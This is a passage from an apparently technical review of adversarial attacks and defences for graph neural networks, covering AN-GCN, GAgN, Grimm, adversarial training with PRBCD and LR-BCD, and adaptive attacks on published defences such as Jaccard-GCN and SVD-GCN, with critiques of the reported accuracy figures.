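| 100 | 96 | 100 | 95 | 96 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 72.8 |

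The GCN column shows an evasion attack on a trained model. For ChebNet, GAT and GraphSAGE, the experimenters retrained each model on the graph they had altered to attack the GCN, which is poisoning. They attacked DeepRobust directly, so its column comes closer to an adaptive attack than anything in the DefNet papers. The figures are all multiples of ten for ten targets and whole numbers for a hundred, which a single set of targets could produce, so the experimenters probably didn't repeat the tests. If so, the 100% in the first row describes one node per model.

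It is also unclear which defence "DeepRobust" was. DeepRobust is a software library of attacks and defences, and the journal version cites the library's paper. The preprint cites two defences for the 72.8% figure, RGCN in its introduction and Pro-GNN in its experiments. A later paper from the same group attributes the figure to a defence based on robust aggregation. The result shows that some defence failed against a white-box attacker, but it can't be used to rank defences.

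Even the 93.1% for the GCN is hard to interpret without an edge count, because an attacker who may rewrite the whole graph has far more power than one with a small budget. When the number of changes allowed to the influencer version of Nettack was limited to the target's degree plus two, a GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly.

### What the proof of vulnerability establishes

Besides claiming a successful attack, Liu and colleagues write that they "strictly prove the vulnerability of GCNs". The proof relies on G-EPA's similarity to ordinary training. Since a GNN with enough parameters can in theory compute any function, they conclude that G-EPA can likewise produce any output, whatever the weights are.

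That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theoretical result is about weights that someone can choose freely, whereas in G-EPA the weights are frozen and the attacker chooses only zeros and ones. The toy classifier from the first section, which labels a node positive if the average over its neighbourhood is above zero, is a counterexample. If every node has a positive value, every average is positive, and no set of edges can produce a negative label.

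The success rates suggest that real graphs usually contain enough variety for some set of edges to flip most predictions. This is an experimental finding with exceptions, as the attack failed on 69 of the 1,000 GCN targets.

The proof then shows only that edges are an input and that an attacker can search for harmful inputs. The same is true of node features, which AN-GCN still uses. Optimising those features with AN-GCN's weights frozen would again have the same form as training. If that similarity proved GCNs vulnerable through their edges, it would also prove AN-GCN vulnerable through its features.

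### Which changes can still affect AN-GCN

AN-GCN doesn't use the edges after training, so attackers who add or delete edges later can't change its predictions, however many edges they change. This follows from the design and needs no experiment, and Liu and colleagues don't report one.

However, a defender could get the same protection without the GAN by training an ordinary spectral classifier, computing the eigenvector matrix $U$ once from the clean graph and storing it with the weights. As long as the classifier keeps using the stored $U$, later edge changes can't affect it. The generator could add secrecy. Together with the eigenvalues, $U$ reveals every edge, because $U\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N)\,U^\top$ is the Laplacian, while generated positions need not reveal any. Anonymity is part of AN-GCN's name and one of its stated aims, but neither version tests whether someone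 could recover edges from the trained model, which may still contain traces of the true positions.

An attacker can still alter the training graph, which matters more for a model that needs frequent retraining. AN-GCN has no position for a new node, so the lender would have to retrain it to score new customers. A connection forged in March doesn't affect the stored model, but it enters the training data at the next retraining unless someone finds and removes it first.

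Genuine changes to the edges also have no effect on predictions until the next retraining, even if a customer gains many reliable contacts or a paper gains fifty citations from another field. A GCN would use the new edges immediately, along with any forged ones.

Features are exposed after training as well. The previous section showed that the trained model computes the scores of node $v$ as $\sum_m a_{vm}\,x_mW$, where $a_{vm}$ is the learned weight that node $m$ has for node $v$. If an attacker raises feature $k$ of node $m$ by 1, the score of $v$ for class $c$ changes by

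$$a_{vm}\,W_{kc}$$

before the final non-linear step. An attacker who knows the model can compute this effect for every node and feature and pick the largest, without needing approximate gradients. For example, take the heat weights from the three-node path, 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, and features of 1, 0 and −1. Node 1 has a score of $0.53-0.16=0.37$. If the attacker changes node 2's feature from 0 to −1.5, the score drops to −0.11 and the label flips.

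In a two-layer GCN, the prediction for a node depends only on the features of nodes up to two steps away. In AN-GCN, it can depend on the features of any node with a large enough weight. Feature attacks on ordinary GNNs tend to be weaker than edge attacks, at least in poisoning, but this may not hold for a model that combines features from the whole graph. Liu and colleagues do not report testing a feature attack on AN-GCN.

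### Two simpler classifiers without edges

The simplest way to ignore later edge changes is to save a GNN's predictions on the clean graph and return them on request, which has the same effect as the stored graph from the first section. Gosch and colleagues prove that, in the transductive setting, memorising the clean graph solves the worst-case training problem if the GNN has the lowest possible error on that graph. This is because no model can have a lower error under attack than the best model has without an attack.

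An experiment by Akhondzadeh and colleagues shows how effective this trick can appear. For completeness, they repeated their evasion attacks in the transductive setting, where the gradient attack PRBCD, with a budget of 20% of the edges, reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 56.9%. Returning the same GCN's stored predictions from the clean graph would have avoided any loss of accuracy.

AN-GCN should be compared with a table of stored predictions, because both cover a fixed set of nodes and need a clean graph to start from. In the AN-GCN experiments, a GAT reached 84.1% accuracy on the clean Cora graph and AN-GCN reached 82.6%, so storing the GAT's predictions would have given higher accuracy with less effort. Later changes to node features wouldn't affect the table. They can change AN-GCN's predictions, which allows for genuine updates but also for forged ones.

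The other simple option is a classifier that reads only each node's own features. It can handle new nodes, and false edges can't harm it even during training, but ignoring the edges usually lowers accuracy. In the experiments that introduced the GAT, a multilayer network of this kind classified 55.1% of test papers correctly on Cora and 46.5% on Citeseer, compared with 83.0% and 72.5% for the GAT. It can still be the better choice on a poisoned graph, as Mettack's results on Citeseer showed.

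AN-GCN's reported accuracy is far higher than features alone seem to provide. If the figure is right, the model must have retained useful information from the training graph or the labels.

### The accuracy figures and the labels behind them

The abstracts of both versions give an accuracy of 82.7%, but the result in the Cora experiments is 82.27%, so a digit may be missing from the abstracts. The Mettack experiments include a separate result of 82.63% for the clean graph. The comparison model, a single-layer GCN, had a best accuracy of 79.34% during training. The gain is therefore 2.93 percentage points, which the journal version misprints as 0.0293%.

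A single-layer GCN is a weak baseline. In the Mettack experiments, the standard GCN reached 80.02% accuracy on the clean graph, while RGCN, a defence that represents nodes as Gaussian distributions, reached 83.19% and the GAT reached 84.08%. AN-GCN beat the GCNs but not the best models. Liu and colleagues also chose the final model, from epoch 1,475, after looking at the accuracy curve. If that curve came from the test nodes, choosing the model this way somewhat inflated the result.

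A more serious concern is that the generator may have been trained on the labels of test nodes. Its loss falls when the discriminator assigns the position generated for node $v$ to the true class of $v$. The algorithm draws $v$ at random, without restricting the draw to labelled training nodes, and neither version of the paper states how the experimenters split the nodes into training and test sets.

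If training drew from all nodes, the generator was trained on the test labels. The noise identifies each node almost perfectly, so the generator could learn a position for each node that leads to the correct label. The 82.27% would then be accuracy on the training data, where simply storing the labels would give 100%.

Suppose instead that they drew only labelled nodes. The generator would never train on a test node's noise, so it would have to interpolate from the noise of nodes with nearby numbers. If paper 17 is about neural networks, paper 19 is about genetic algorithms and paper 18 is a test node, the generated position of paper 18 would probably resemble that of paper 17, paper 19 or a mixture of the two, even though the numbering is arbitrary. Paper 18's own words would add just one term to a sum over thousands of nodes. Unless the numbering happens to follow the classes, the predictions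 should be little better than guesses, and an accuracy of 82% would be very hard to explain.

A third possibility is that the code labels the unlabelled nodes with the discriminator's own predictions at the true positions. The generator would then learn to reproduce those predictions, and 82% could be a legitimate test result, but AN-GCN would in effect be a complicated way of storing predictions. However, both versions define the label in the loss as the node's real label, so this explanation can hold only if the published description is wrong.

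Until someone establishes which nodes the experimenters sampled, the 82.27% is poor evidence that AN-GCN can classify nodes whose labels it hasn't seen.

### Results on poisoned graphs

The experiments test AN-GCN against only one attack, Mettack, which poisons the training graph, although Liu and colleagues treat poisoning as secondary. The preprint reports these accuracies on Cora, in per cent.

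| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | RGCN | AN-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.02 | 84.08 | 83.19 | 82.63 |
| 5% | 76.60 | 80.15 | 76.90 | 80.92 |
| 10% | 70.52 | 75.03 | 72.35 | 79.28 |
| 15% | 64.82 | 69.23 | 66.22 | 79.10 |
| 20% | 59.02 | 59.03 | 59.01 | 78.80 |
| 25% | 47.60 | 55.08 | 50.53 | 77.90 |

At the largest budget, AN-GCN lost 4.7 percentage points of accuracy and the GCN lost 32.4. On Citeseer, AN-GCN's accuracy fell from 72.92% to 69.90% and the GCN's from 72.03% to 56.73%. The GAT was the most accurate model on both clean graphs, and on Citeseer it was still the most accurate with 5% of edges changed.

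The absence of edges from the trained model can't be what protected AN-GCN in this test. AN-GCN computes its true positions from the training graph, which here contains the forged edges, and Mettack does most of its damage by corrupting what a model learns in training.

AN-GCN may simply differ from the model the attack was meant for. Attackers usually compute Mettack on a GCN surrogate, and Liu and colleagues don't mention adapting it to AN-GCN. An attack computed on AN-GCN itself might do more damage.

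Leaked test labels could also explain why accuracy hardly depends on the poisoning in the last column of the table. If the generator trained on the labels of all nodes, it could find positions that lead to the right classes even when many edges are false. A good defence could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that the labels leaked. Repeating the experiment with the test labels withheld from both networks would show how much of the 77.9% remains.

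### GAgN and Grimm

In 2025 the same group published two defences that use the graph's edges again, without a GAN. In *Graph Agent Network*, Liu, Li and colleagues presented GAgN, which turns each node into a small agent with access mainly to its direct neighbours. The agents exchange features and some of their trained functions over several rounds. Each agent learns how much attention to give its neighbours, how to predict a node's degree from its features, and how to estimate whether two nodes are likely to be neighbours. GAgN first marks edges with low attention as suspicious, then uses the degree and neighbour predictions to decide which of them are false.

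This filter worked well against Mettack on Cora. Attention alone caught 85.5% of the false edges but also flagged 5.6% of the genuine ones. With all three functions, GAgN caught 83.0% and wrongly flagged only 0.9%. With 20% of edges changed, GAgN's classification accuracy was 77.0% on Cora and 70.5% on Citeseer, compared with 78.8% and 70.0% for AN-GCN. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate papers, but Liu and colleagues didn't test GAgN against AN-GCN directly.

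They also tested five older defences with a second attack, G-EPA, using each defence as its own surrogate. They argue that GAgN has no global input and output for an attacker to use this way, so they tested it on the graphs computed against the others. GAgN lost 2.1 points on Cora, while the older defences lost between 8.9 and 9.5. The test was unequal because each older defence faced an attack made for it, while GAgN faced only transferred ones. An attacker could still train a copy of GAgN and look for edges that mislead it, and GAgN's differentiable loss functions should make this easier.

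The results of the second attack also look odd. The five older defences have 15 results across Citeseer, PolBlogs and Pubmed. In 14 of these, accuracy is exactly 8.50 points lower than under the first attack, and in the other it is 8.75 points lower. The reported spreads range from about 0.7 to 2.7 points, so separate measurements would almost never agree so closely. The paper doesn't explain the pattern. These figures shouldn't count as evidence until someone has repeated the experiment.

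The group's other defence, *Grimm* (Liu, Li and colleagues), works alongside an existing GNN and repairs the graph during training. It is based on the observation that the features of attacked nodes follow unusual paths from epoch to epoch. Grimm records these paths for nodes and edges. If a node and one of its edges both follow abnormal paths, Grimm deletes the edge. If the node's path is abnormal but its edges look normal, Grimm searches for a deleted edge to restore. It then restores the GNN's weights from some epochs earlier, because the model has already learned from the altered graph.

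Grimm keeps a generator, which produces possible paths from noise, but trains it without a discriminator. The generator's loss comes from a bound on how much the direction of a path can change between epochs. Grimm discards the generated paths that resemble those from a trusted part of the graph and uses the rest to detect abnormal behaviour. The generated data therefore serve as examples of what is not normal, as they did in the complement generator of Dai and colleagues.

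When Mettack changed 20% of the edges in Cora, Grimm raised a GCN's accuracy from 59.0% to 73.5%, a GAT's from 59.1% to 73.8% and GraphSAGE's from 63.9% to 79.5%. AN-GCN is again missing from the comparison, although the baseline figures for the GCN and RGCN are identical to those in the AN-GCN preprint. At face value, AN-GCN's 78.8% was better than Grimm's results with the GCN and GAT, but not with GraphSAGE. Liu and colleagues don't say why they abandoned the earlier design, but they criticise defences that can't handle growing graphs, which is one of AN-GCN's main limits.

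Unlike AN-GCN, Grimm is designed mainly to defend against poisoning, and it needs only part of the training graph to be known to be clean. In the experiments, a randomly chosen tenth of each graph was guaranteed to be free of false edges, but a real defender would have to know where such a region is. When the trusted paths came from outside the attacked graph, accuracy on Cora fell to 71.0% with the GCN, 65.7% with the GAT and 75.4% with GraphSAGE. None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the detectors and tried to keep the false edges' paths looking normal.

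## How a learned generator differs from training on worst-case edge changes

Worst-case adversarial training attacks the current model at each training step to produce the altered graph, so it needs no generator. Kaidi Xu and colleagues presented the first version for GNNs that uses a gradient-based attack in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*.

### Training on attacked edges

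The attack has to search a huge number of combinations of edge flips. Xu and colleagues give each pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$, which is 1 if the attack flips the pair and 0 if it doesn't. The altered matrix is then

$$A'_{ij}=A_{ij}+(1-2A_{ij})\,s_{ij}.$$

Each variable $s_{ij}$ can then take any value between 0 and 1. At $s_{ij}=0.3$, a missing edge gains a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge drops to 0.7. The loss now varies smoothly with these variables, so it has a gradient. One round of training has five steps.

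1. Compute how the loss responds to each variable, and move all of them a step in the direction that increases it.
2. Project the result onto the budget $\Delta$. First cut the variables off at 0 and 1. If they still add up to more than $\Delta$, subtract the same number from all of them before the cut-off, and adjust that number until the total is exactly $\Delta$.
3. Repeat these two steps (20 times in the original experiments).
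4. Treat each variable as a probability, draw several sets of whole edge flips, and keep the most damaging set within the budget.
5. Take a gradient step on the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered graph, and start again.

The training algorithm as printed omits step 4 and updates the weights on a graph with fractional edges. Xu and colleagues sample whole edge flips only when they attack a trained model. The later version by Gosch and colleagues also samples them during training.

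The toy example shows why the attack repeats its gradient steps. A node with value 0.2 has neighbours at 1 and 0.5, and the attacker may make two changes to lower the average of the three values, which is 0.57. The candidates are deleting the edge to 1, deleting the edge to 0.5, adding an edge to −1 and adding an edge to −1.2. With a step size of 2, the first step and projection give these changes weights of 0.12, 0, 0.88 and 1. This favours the two new edges, which would bring the average to −0.1. But a change has more effect the further the neighbour's value is from the current average. Once the average is below zero, 1 is further away than −1, so later steps shift weight from adding the edge to −1 to deleting the edge to 1. After about fifteen steps the weights are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which is the best pair of changes and lowers the average to −0.17.

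In the original experiments, an attack on 5% of the edges gave an ordinary GCN an error rate of 28.0% on Cora and 36.0% on Citeseer. Adversarial training at 5% reduced these to 22.0% and 32.2% without raising the error on the clean graphs, but the protection hardly extended to larger attacks. When the attack changed 10% of Cora's edges, the model trained at 5% had an error rate of 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for the ordinary one. Training at 20% helped against attacks of that size (33.5% instead of 40.2%), but it raised the clean error from 18.1% to 21.3% and gave worse results against the 5% attack than training at 5% did.

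Training on worst-case edge changes takes a lot of computation and memory. Xu and colleagues needed 1,000 weight updates instead of the usual 200, with 20 attack steps before each update, so they computed roughly a hundred times as many gradients. The attack also stores a variable for every pair of nodes, which Gosch and colleagues estimate would take several terabytes of memory on arXiv, a citation graph of about 170,000 papers.

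### Perturbing hidden vectors or features

Two cheaper methods keep a worst-case adversary but let it change something other than edges. Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, perturb the output of the GCN's first layer, $H^{(1)}$, which already combines the features with the edges. Their method, LatGCN, adds a vector $\zeta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to each node's hidden vector. It then penalises the largest change that these additions can cause in the second layer, before any non-linear step:

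$$R=\max_{\|\zeta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\hat A\,\zeta\,W^{(1)}\big\|^2 .$$

This maximum is easier to approximate than the best set of edge flips because the variables are continuous and each node has its own limit. On Cora, LatGCN increased the time per epoch from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds and accuracy on the clean graph from 81.4% to 82.3%. Nettack misled fewer targets than with an ordinary GCN. These tests were transductive, and Nettack computes its changes on its own simplified surrogate, so the results don't show how LatGCN would perform against an adaptive attack.

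Jin and Zhang discuss a worry first raised about text classifiers, that a perturbed word embedding may not correspond to any word. They reply that perturbations of a hidden layer are more likely than perturbations of the raw input to resemble real data. But the formula limits only the length of the perturbations. If training let the toy node's average move by 0.1, it would cover every value from 0.47 to 0.67. The four single edge changes give averages of 0.6, 0.35, 0.175 and 0.125, so the range includes many values that none of them produces and leaves out the most harmful ones. The second layer also averages over the clean edges in $\hat A$, whereas a real attack would alter that step too.

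GraphAT, the method of Feng and colleagues, perturbs the node features. For each node $i$ it looks for the small change that makes the node's prediction differ most from its neighbours' predictions,

$$r_i=\arg\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j\in N_i} d\big(f(x_i+r),\,f(x_j)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the predicted class probabilities and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Training then reduces this difference. GraphAT finds $r_i$ with one gradient computation and needs one further pass through the network, so it is far cheaper than training on edge flips. It should help against harmful changes to features, including those that spread along edges. Against forged edges it could be counterproductive if they are already in the training graph, because it would push the predictions of falsely linked nodes towards each other.

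Feng and colleagues object that a GAN's two networks double both the computation and the work of tuning, and that each new application may need its own design, whereas GraphAT can be added to an existing GNN. The objection about computation is reasonable when comparing GANs with GraphAT, but a GAN that only doubled the computation would still need far less than the edge training described above. GraphAT's tuning advantage is also smaller than it sounds, because it adds three settings, which Feng and colleagues chose from a grid of 90 combinations. An extended version, GraphVAT, adds three more settings with another 90 combinations. On clean graphs, GraphVAT reached 73.7% accuracy on Citeseer and 82.6% on Cora, both within a percentage point of GraphSGAN's results.

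### What the two kinds of adversary optimise

The following table compares these methods with the generators from earlier sections. The DefNet entry is based on a literal reading of the formula, in which the generator transforms embeddings.

| Method | What the adversary produces | Its objective improves when | Limit on its output | Is the output an edge attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge training | edge flips | the classifier's loss rises | number of flips | yes, after drawing whole flips |
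| LatGCN | changes to hidden vectors | the model's output moves | length of each change | not necessarily |
| GraphAT | changes to features | a node's prediction departs from its neighbours' | length of each change | no, the edges stay the same |
| GraphSGAN | node vectors | their average internal features match those of real nodes | none | no |
| NAGNN | features of an extra node | the discriminator predicts the reference node's class | none | no, the neighbours are genuine |
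| DefNet | embeddings | the discriminator takes them for clean | none | not necessarily |
| AN-GCN | node positions | the discriminator predicts the node's true class | none | not necessarily |

NAGNN and AN-GCN differ most sharply from edge training, since their generators do better when the classifier is right.

A generator trained to make its output look clean has yet another goal. Suppose it could choose only among real edge changes, and its discriminator had learned that clean nodes have averages between 0.4 and 1.6 or between −1.6 and −0.4. If the generator deletes the toy node's edge to the neighbor with value 0.5, the average becomes 0.6, so the node still looks clean and keeps its label. The worst-case pair of changes gives an average of −0.17, which flips the label but falls between the two clean ranges, so the discriminator would classify the node as attacked. The generator would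 therefore avoid this pair, even though it is the most important one to include in training.

The two goals can coincide. With three changes, an attacker can delete both edges and add one to −1.2, which gives an average of −0.5. This attack does the most damage and also makes the node look like an ordinary member of the negative class. But the generator's loss does not favor it over the harmless deletion, so the classifier may never train on it.

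A generator could act as a worst-case adversary if its loss included the classifier's errors and its output had to be a set of edge flips within the budget. Once trained, it might find an attack in a single pass instead of 20 gradient steps. Such a generator would be a learned version of the attack used in edge training, and it would not need a discriminator.

### How self-training inflated the first results

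The right training objective doesn't guarantee a robust model. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the gains Xu and colleagues reported came from self-training, where a first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels for all the others. A second model then trains on both the real labels and these pseudo-labels.

In the transductive setting, the unlabelled training nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns a model's clean-graph prediction for each test node before it is tested. On Cora, a GCN with self-training alone was almost as robust as one that also used adversarial training. Adversarial training without self-training could make the GCN less robust. Gosch and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures and attack strengths, and on Citeseer.

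Storing the clean graph provably solves the transductive problem, and a further experiment showed that a network can learn a similar trick by itself. GPRGNN, a flexible model, was trained on Cora with pseudo-labels and a budget equal to the number of edges in the graph. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after the attack of Xu and colleagues with the same budget. The most effective of the four attacks only reduced it to 80.6%. The features of the test nodes stay intact, so the model can learn which features go with which pseudo-label and ignore the edges. A nearly flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence of robustness if the model has seen labels or predictions for the test nodes.

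Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation in an inductive setting, where self-training is fair because its pseudo-labels don't belong to the test nodes.

### Learnable diffusion

A GCN mixes information from neighbours in fixed proportions, so its training has little room to respond to forged edges. GPRGNN learns the proportions. An ordinary two-layer network first turns the features into a matrix $H$ of class scores, and the model then computes

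$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{\,k}H\Big).$$

The term for $k$ carries information from up to $k$ steps away, and training sets its weight $\gamma_k$. If $\gamma_0$ is the only nonzero weight, the model ignores the edges.

Suppose a toy version combines the node's own value of 0.2 with the average over its neighbourhood, which the worst two changes lower to −0.17. With a weight of 0.2 on the node's own value and 0.8 on the average, the result is −0.09 and the label flips. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.05 and the label stays the same. Adversarial training can find such weights because it includes the attacked averages in the training data, but the model then learns less from genuine neighbours.

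That tradeoff depends on which attacks the training includes. When training limited only the total number of changes, GPRGNN put nearly all its weight on $k=0$ and $k=2$, with a little on $k=4$ and almost none on odd $k$. An even number of steps can lead back to the starting node, so these terms mostly carry the node's own information, and the model was robust largely because it made little use of the graph.

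### A budget for each node

To avoid this outcome, Gosch and colleagues developed an attack called LR-BCD, which limits the changes at each node as well as the total. It extends PRBCD, which saves memory by examining a random block of node pairs at a time, keeping the promising ones and replacing the rest. LR-BCD accepts pairs in order from highest value to lowest. It skips any pair that includes a node whose budget has run out, and it stops when the total budget is used up.

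In most experiments, the local budget is half the node's degree, rounded down. The toy node has two neighbours, so the attacker may change only one of its edges. The average therefore can't fall below 0.125, and the label is safe. GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD kept using the graph, and its learned weights were closer to those from ordinary training.

The limit makes sense because an attacker who replaces all of a paper's neighbours may have changed its correct class. However, a node with one neighbour has a local budget of zero, so LR-BCD never changes its edges, and most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours. A real attacker could easily add a false edge there. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear rule for setting local budgets and leave the choice to experts in each application.

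### Accuracy with and without adversarial training

The table gives percentage accuracy on the test nodes when the attacker may change 25% of the edges. Gosch and colleagues computed each attack on the model under test, so the attacks are adaptive. The last column gives results for the model trained against the same kind of attack with a budget of 20%.

| Dataset | Attack | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
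|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | LR-BCD | 45.3 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Citeseer | PRBCD | 38.0 | 45.9 | 57.6 | 64.3 |
| Cora | LR-BCD | 47.9 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora | PRBCD | 44.1 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 66.3 |
| Cora-ML | LR-BCD | 48.5 | 57.1 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| Cora-ML | PRBCD | 38.0 | 46.6 | 54.9 | 69.0 |
| Pubmed | LR-BCD | 52.8 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |
| Pubmed | PRBCD | 39.3 | 42.7 | 50.8 | 68.8 |

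The full method is much more robust than a GCN and at least as accurate on the clean graphs. Adversarial training accounts for only part of the gain in robustness. On Citeseer under LR-BCD, accuracy rises by 24.8 points, of which the change of model contributes 5.5, self-training 12.9 and adversarial training 6.4. Self-training also adds more than adversarial training on Cora. On Cora-ML and Pubmed, adversarial training adds more, up to 18 points on Pubmed under PRBCD. The averages cover only three random splits, with standard errors of up to about five points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The inductive experiments on these four datasets also don't include adversarial training without self-training.

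The choice of model matters a lot. Adding adversarial training to a self-trained GCN changed its accuracy by between −1.7 and +3.6 points in the same eight settings. This is consistent with the explanation that a GCN can't adjust how it mixes information from neighbours.

These figures hold only for two gradient attacks, but Gosch and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack. The model classifies each node in 100,000 random variants of the graph, and the majority vote becomes the prediction. Each variant loses about 60% of the original edges and gains new ones between about 1% of the unconnected pairs. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a given number of edge changes can't alter the prediction. On Citeseer, the share of nodes classified correctly and guaranteed against any three added edges was 1.7% for the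 GCN, 44.1% for the ordinary GPRGNN, and 69.1% for the GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training against LR-BCD. The guarantee covers far fewer changes than the attacks in the table make, and the effect of self-training again isn't shown separately.

The results were weaker on arXiv, the largest graph. All its training nodes have labels, so there was no self-training. Training GPRGNN against LR-BCD raised its accuracy under that attack by 0.4 to 1.3 points at budgets from 1% to 10%. Under PRBCD, accuracy fell at every budget, including from 50.3% to 48.4% at the largest, and clean accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.9%. APPNP, a model with fixed mixing weights, gained more at the larger budgets. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure explains this. They also made training on a graph of this size practical, with less than 20 gigabytes of memory and about ten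 seconds per epoch.

*Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists adversarial training as one of three main families of defence, alongside methods that clean the graph first and methods that combine neighbours more robustly. Its examples of adversarial training include LatGCN and the work of Xu and colleagues. Adversarial training mainly defends against evasion, though, and Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out of their re-evaluation because of its problems with poisoned graphs.

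Fang and colleagues also found that defended models classify nodes with few neighbours less accurately than well-connected ones. They showed this for two defences that clean the graph, after Mettack had added 25% false edges. It is hard to tell from overall accuracy under LR-BCD whether adversarial training has the same weakness, because that attack does not change the edges of the least connected nodes. Reporting accuracy separately for nodes with one, two and more neighbours, under an attack that is allowed to add at least one edge to each node, would show whether it does.

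## Adaptive attacks and their results against published graph defences

Gosch and colleagues computed their attacks directly on the defended models, which few others had done. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed the field and found that researchers had tested almost every new defence only against static attacks.

A static attack tests only how well a defence suppresses one narrow set of changes to the graph. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, the model's weights and the data, and searches for the most damaging changes within the budget. Real attackers rarely know that much, but a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will probably withstand a less informed one.

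### Getting past a similarity filter

Many defences delete edges between dissimilar nodes, because known attacks tend to add such edges. In the toy example, the node with value 0.2 has neighbours at 1 and 0.5. Suppose the defence deletes every edge whose endpoints differ by more than 1.1, which keeps both genuine edges. A static attacker with two changes deletes the edge to 1 and adds an edge to a node at −1.2, which lowers the average to −0.17 in the undefended model. The defence removes the false edge because its endpoints differ by 1.4, leaving an average of $(0.2+0.5)/2=0.35$. The node keeps its label, so the defence looks successful.

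An attacker who knows the threshold looks for the most harmful node that passes it. A node at −0.8 differs from the target by only 1.0. Deleting the edge to the node at 1 and adding an edge to this one gives $(0.2+0.5-0.8)/3\approx-0.03$, which flips the label with the same budget. The filter still limits the attacker, since two changes would not have been enough if all permitted nodes had values above −0.7. A filter can therefore help against an informed attacker, but less than a static test suggests.

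Jaccard-GCN applies such a filter to citation networks. For each pair of linked papers, it divides the number of words they share by the number that occur in at least one of them, and deletes the edge if the result is too low. Mujkanovic and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past it by linking papers that shared at least one word. These attacks linked papers of different classes as often as attacks on an undefended GCN did, so the filter hardly restricted them. The first working version of the attack took about half an hour to build.

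GNNGuard repeats the comparison in every layer of the network, using the nodes' current vectors. It prunes edges between very dissimilar nodes and weights the others by similarity. In *GNNGUARD*, Zhang and Zitnik (2020) justified this with the finding that the most damaging attacks link nodes with different features and labels. They reported a 15.3% improvement over earlier defences, but called this an average in the abstract and a maximum in the introduction. The adaptive attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features instead. They also deleted more edges than attacks on most other models, and a filter can't restore a deleted edge.

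### Seven defences and four kinds of attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by whether they change the graph, the training or the architecture, and divided these groups further. They picked one defence from most subgroups, and two from the one that cleans the graph before training. They preferred highly cited methods with public code and made their choice before running any attacks, so they did not single out weak defences. Besides Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard, they chose:

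- SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its largest singular values.
- ProGNN, which learns a cleaned version of the graph together with the model's weights.
- RGCN, which represents nodes as Gaussian distributions and gives less weight to uncertain values.
- GRAND, which hides random nodes' features during training and requires consistent predictions.
- Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with a smoothed median.

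The experiments use the largest connected components of Cora-ML (2,485 papers and 5,069 edges) and Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,668 edges), with five random splits. Global attacks target all test nodes and may change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks target a single node and may change up to twice as many edges as the node has. Each split has 120 local targets, with 1 to 25 neighbours each. The experimenters ran both kinds of attack as evasion and as poisoning, and tuned most of the defences and the baseline GCN to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the clean graph.

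### How to build an adaptive attack

The procedure has six steps.

1. Work out how the defence operates, for example whether it filters edges, adds terms to the training loss or changes the architecture.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. Apply edges that fooled a related model, or try every possible edge flip near a target and keep the worst one.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defence itself, starting with a fast one. For poisoning, differentiate through the training process, as Mettack does.
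4. Repair the gradients. Some components block them or make them unstable, so the attacker replaces or removes these components while searching, then tests the result on the complete defence.
5. Choose a loss that rewards actual misclassifications.
6. Tune the attack's settings, such as its step size and number of steps.

Step 5 matters because most earlier attacks maximised cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Suppose there are two classes, and an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class either from 0.10 to 0.01 for a misclassified node or from 0.55 to 0.45 for a correctly classified one. Cross-entropy rises by 2.30 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so the attack would waste its change on a node that was already misclassified. Mujkanovic and colleagues often used the hyperbolic tangent of the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, which levels off once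 a node is clearly misclassified. By this measure, the two changes score 0.02 and 0.40.

SVD-GCN shows why step 4 is necessary. Its approximation discards many false edges, and its gradients are so unstable that ordinary gradient attacks learn little from them. The attackers therefore estimated how well each new edge would survive. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the eigenvectors that the defence keeps, an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ gets the weight

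$$W_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}).$$

Suppose a graph has a hub joined to four other nodes, and a separate pair of nodes joined to each other. A defence that keeps the two largest singular values preserves the hub's edges exactly and erases the edge between the pair. $P_{ii}$ is 1 for the hub, 0.25 for each of its neighbours and 0 for each node in the pair. A new edge to one of the pair has a weight of 0.5 if it comes from the hub and 0.125 if it comes from one of the hub's neighbours. An attacker should therefore connect nodes to hubs, and the strongest attacks on SVD-GCN did join nodes of very high degree. A first working version took about three days.

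ProGNN at first seemed robust because edges that fooled one trained copy fooled another only if both had started from the same random weights. The attackers solved this by training several copies and attacking a randomly chosen one at each step.

### Results under static and adaptive attacks

To compare defences across budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plot accuracy $c(b)$ against the budget $b$ and measure the area above $a$, the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges:

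$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db .$$

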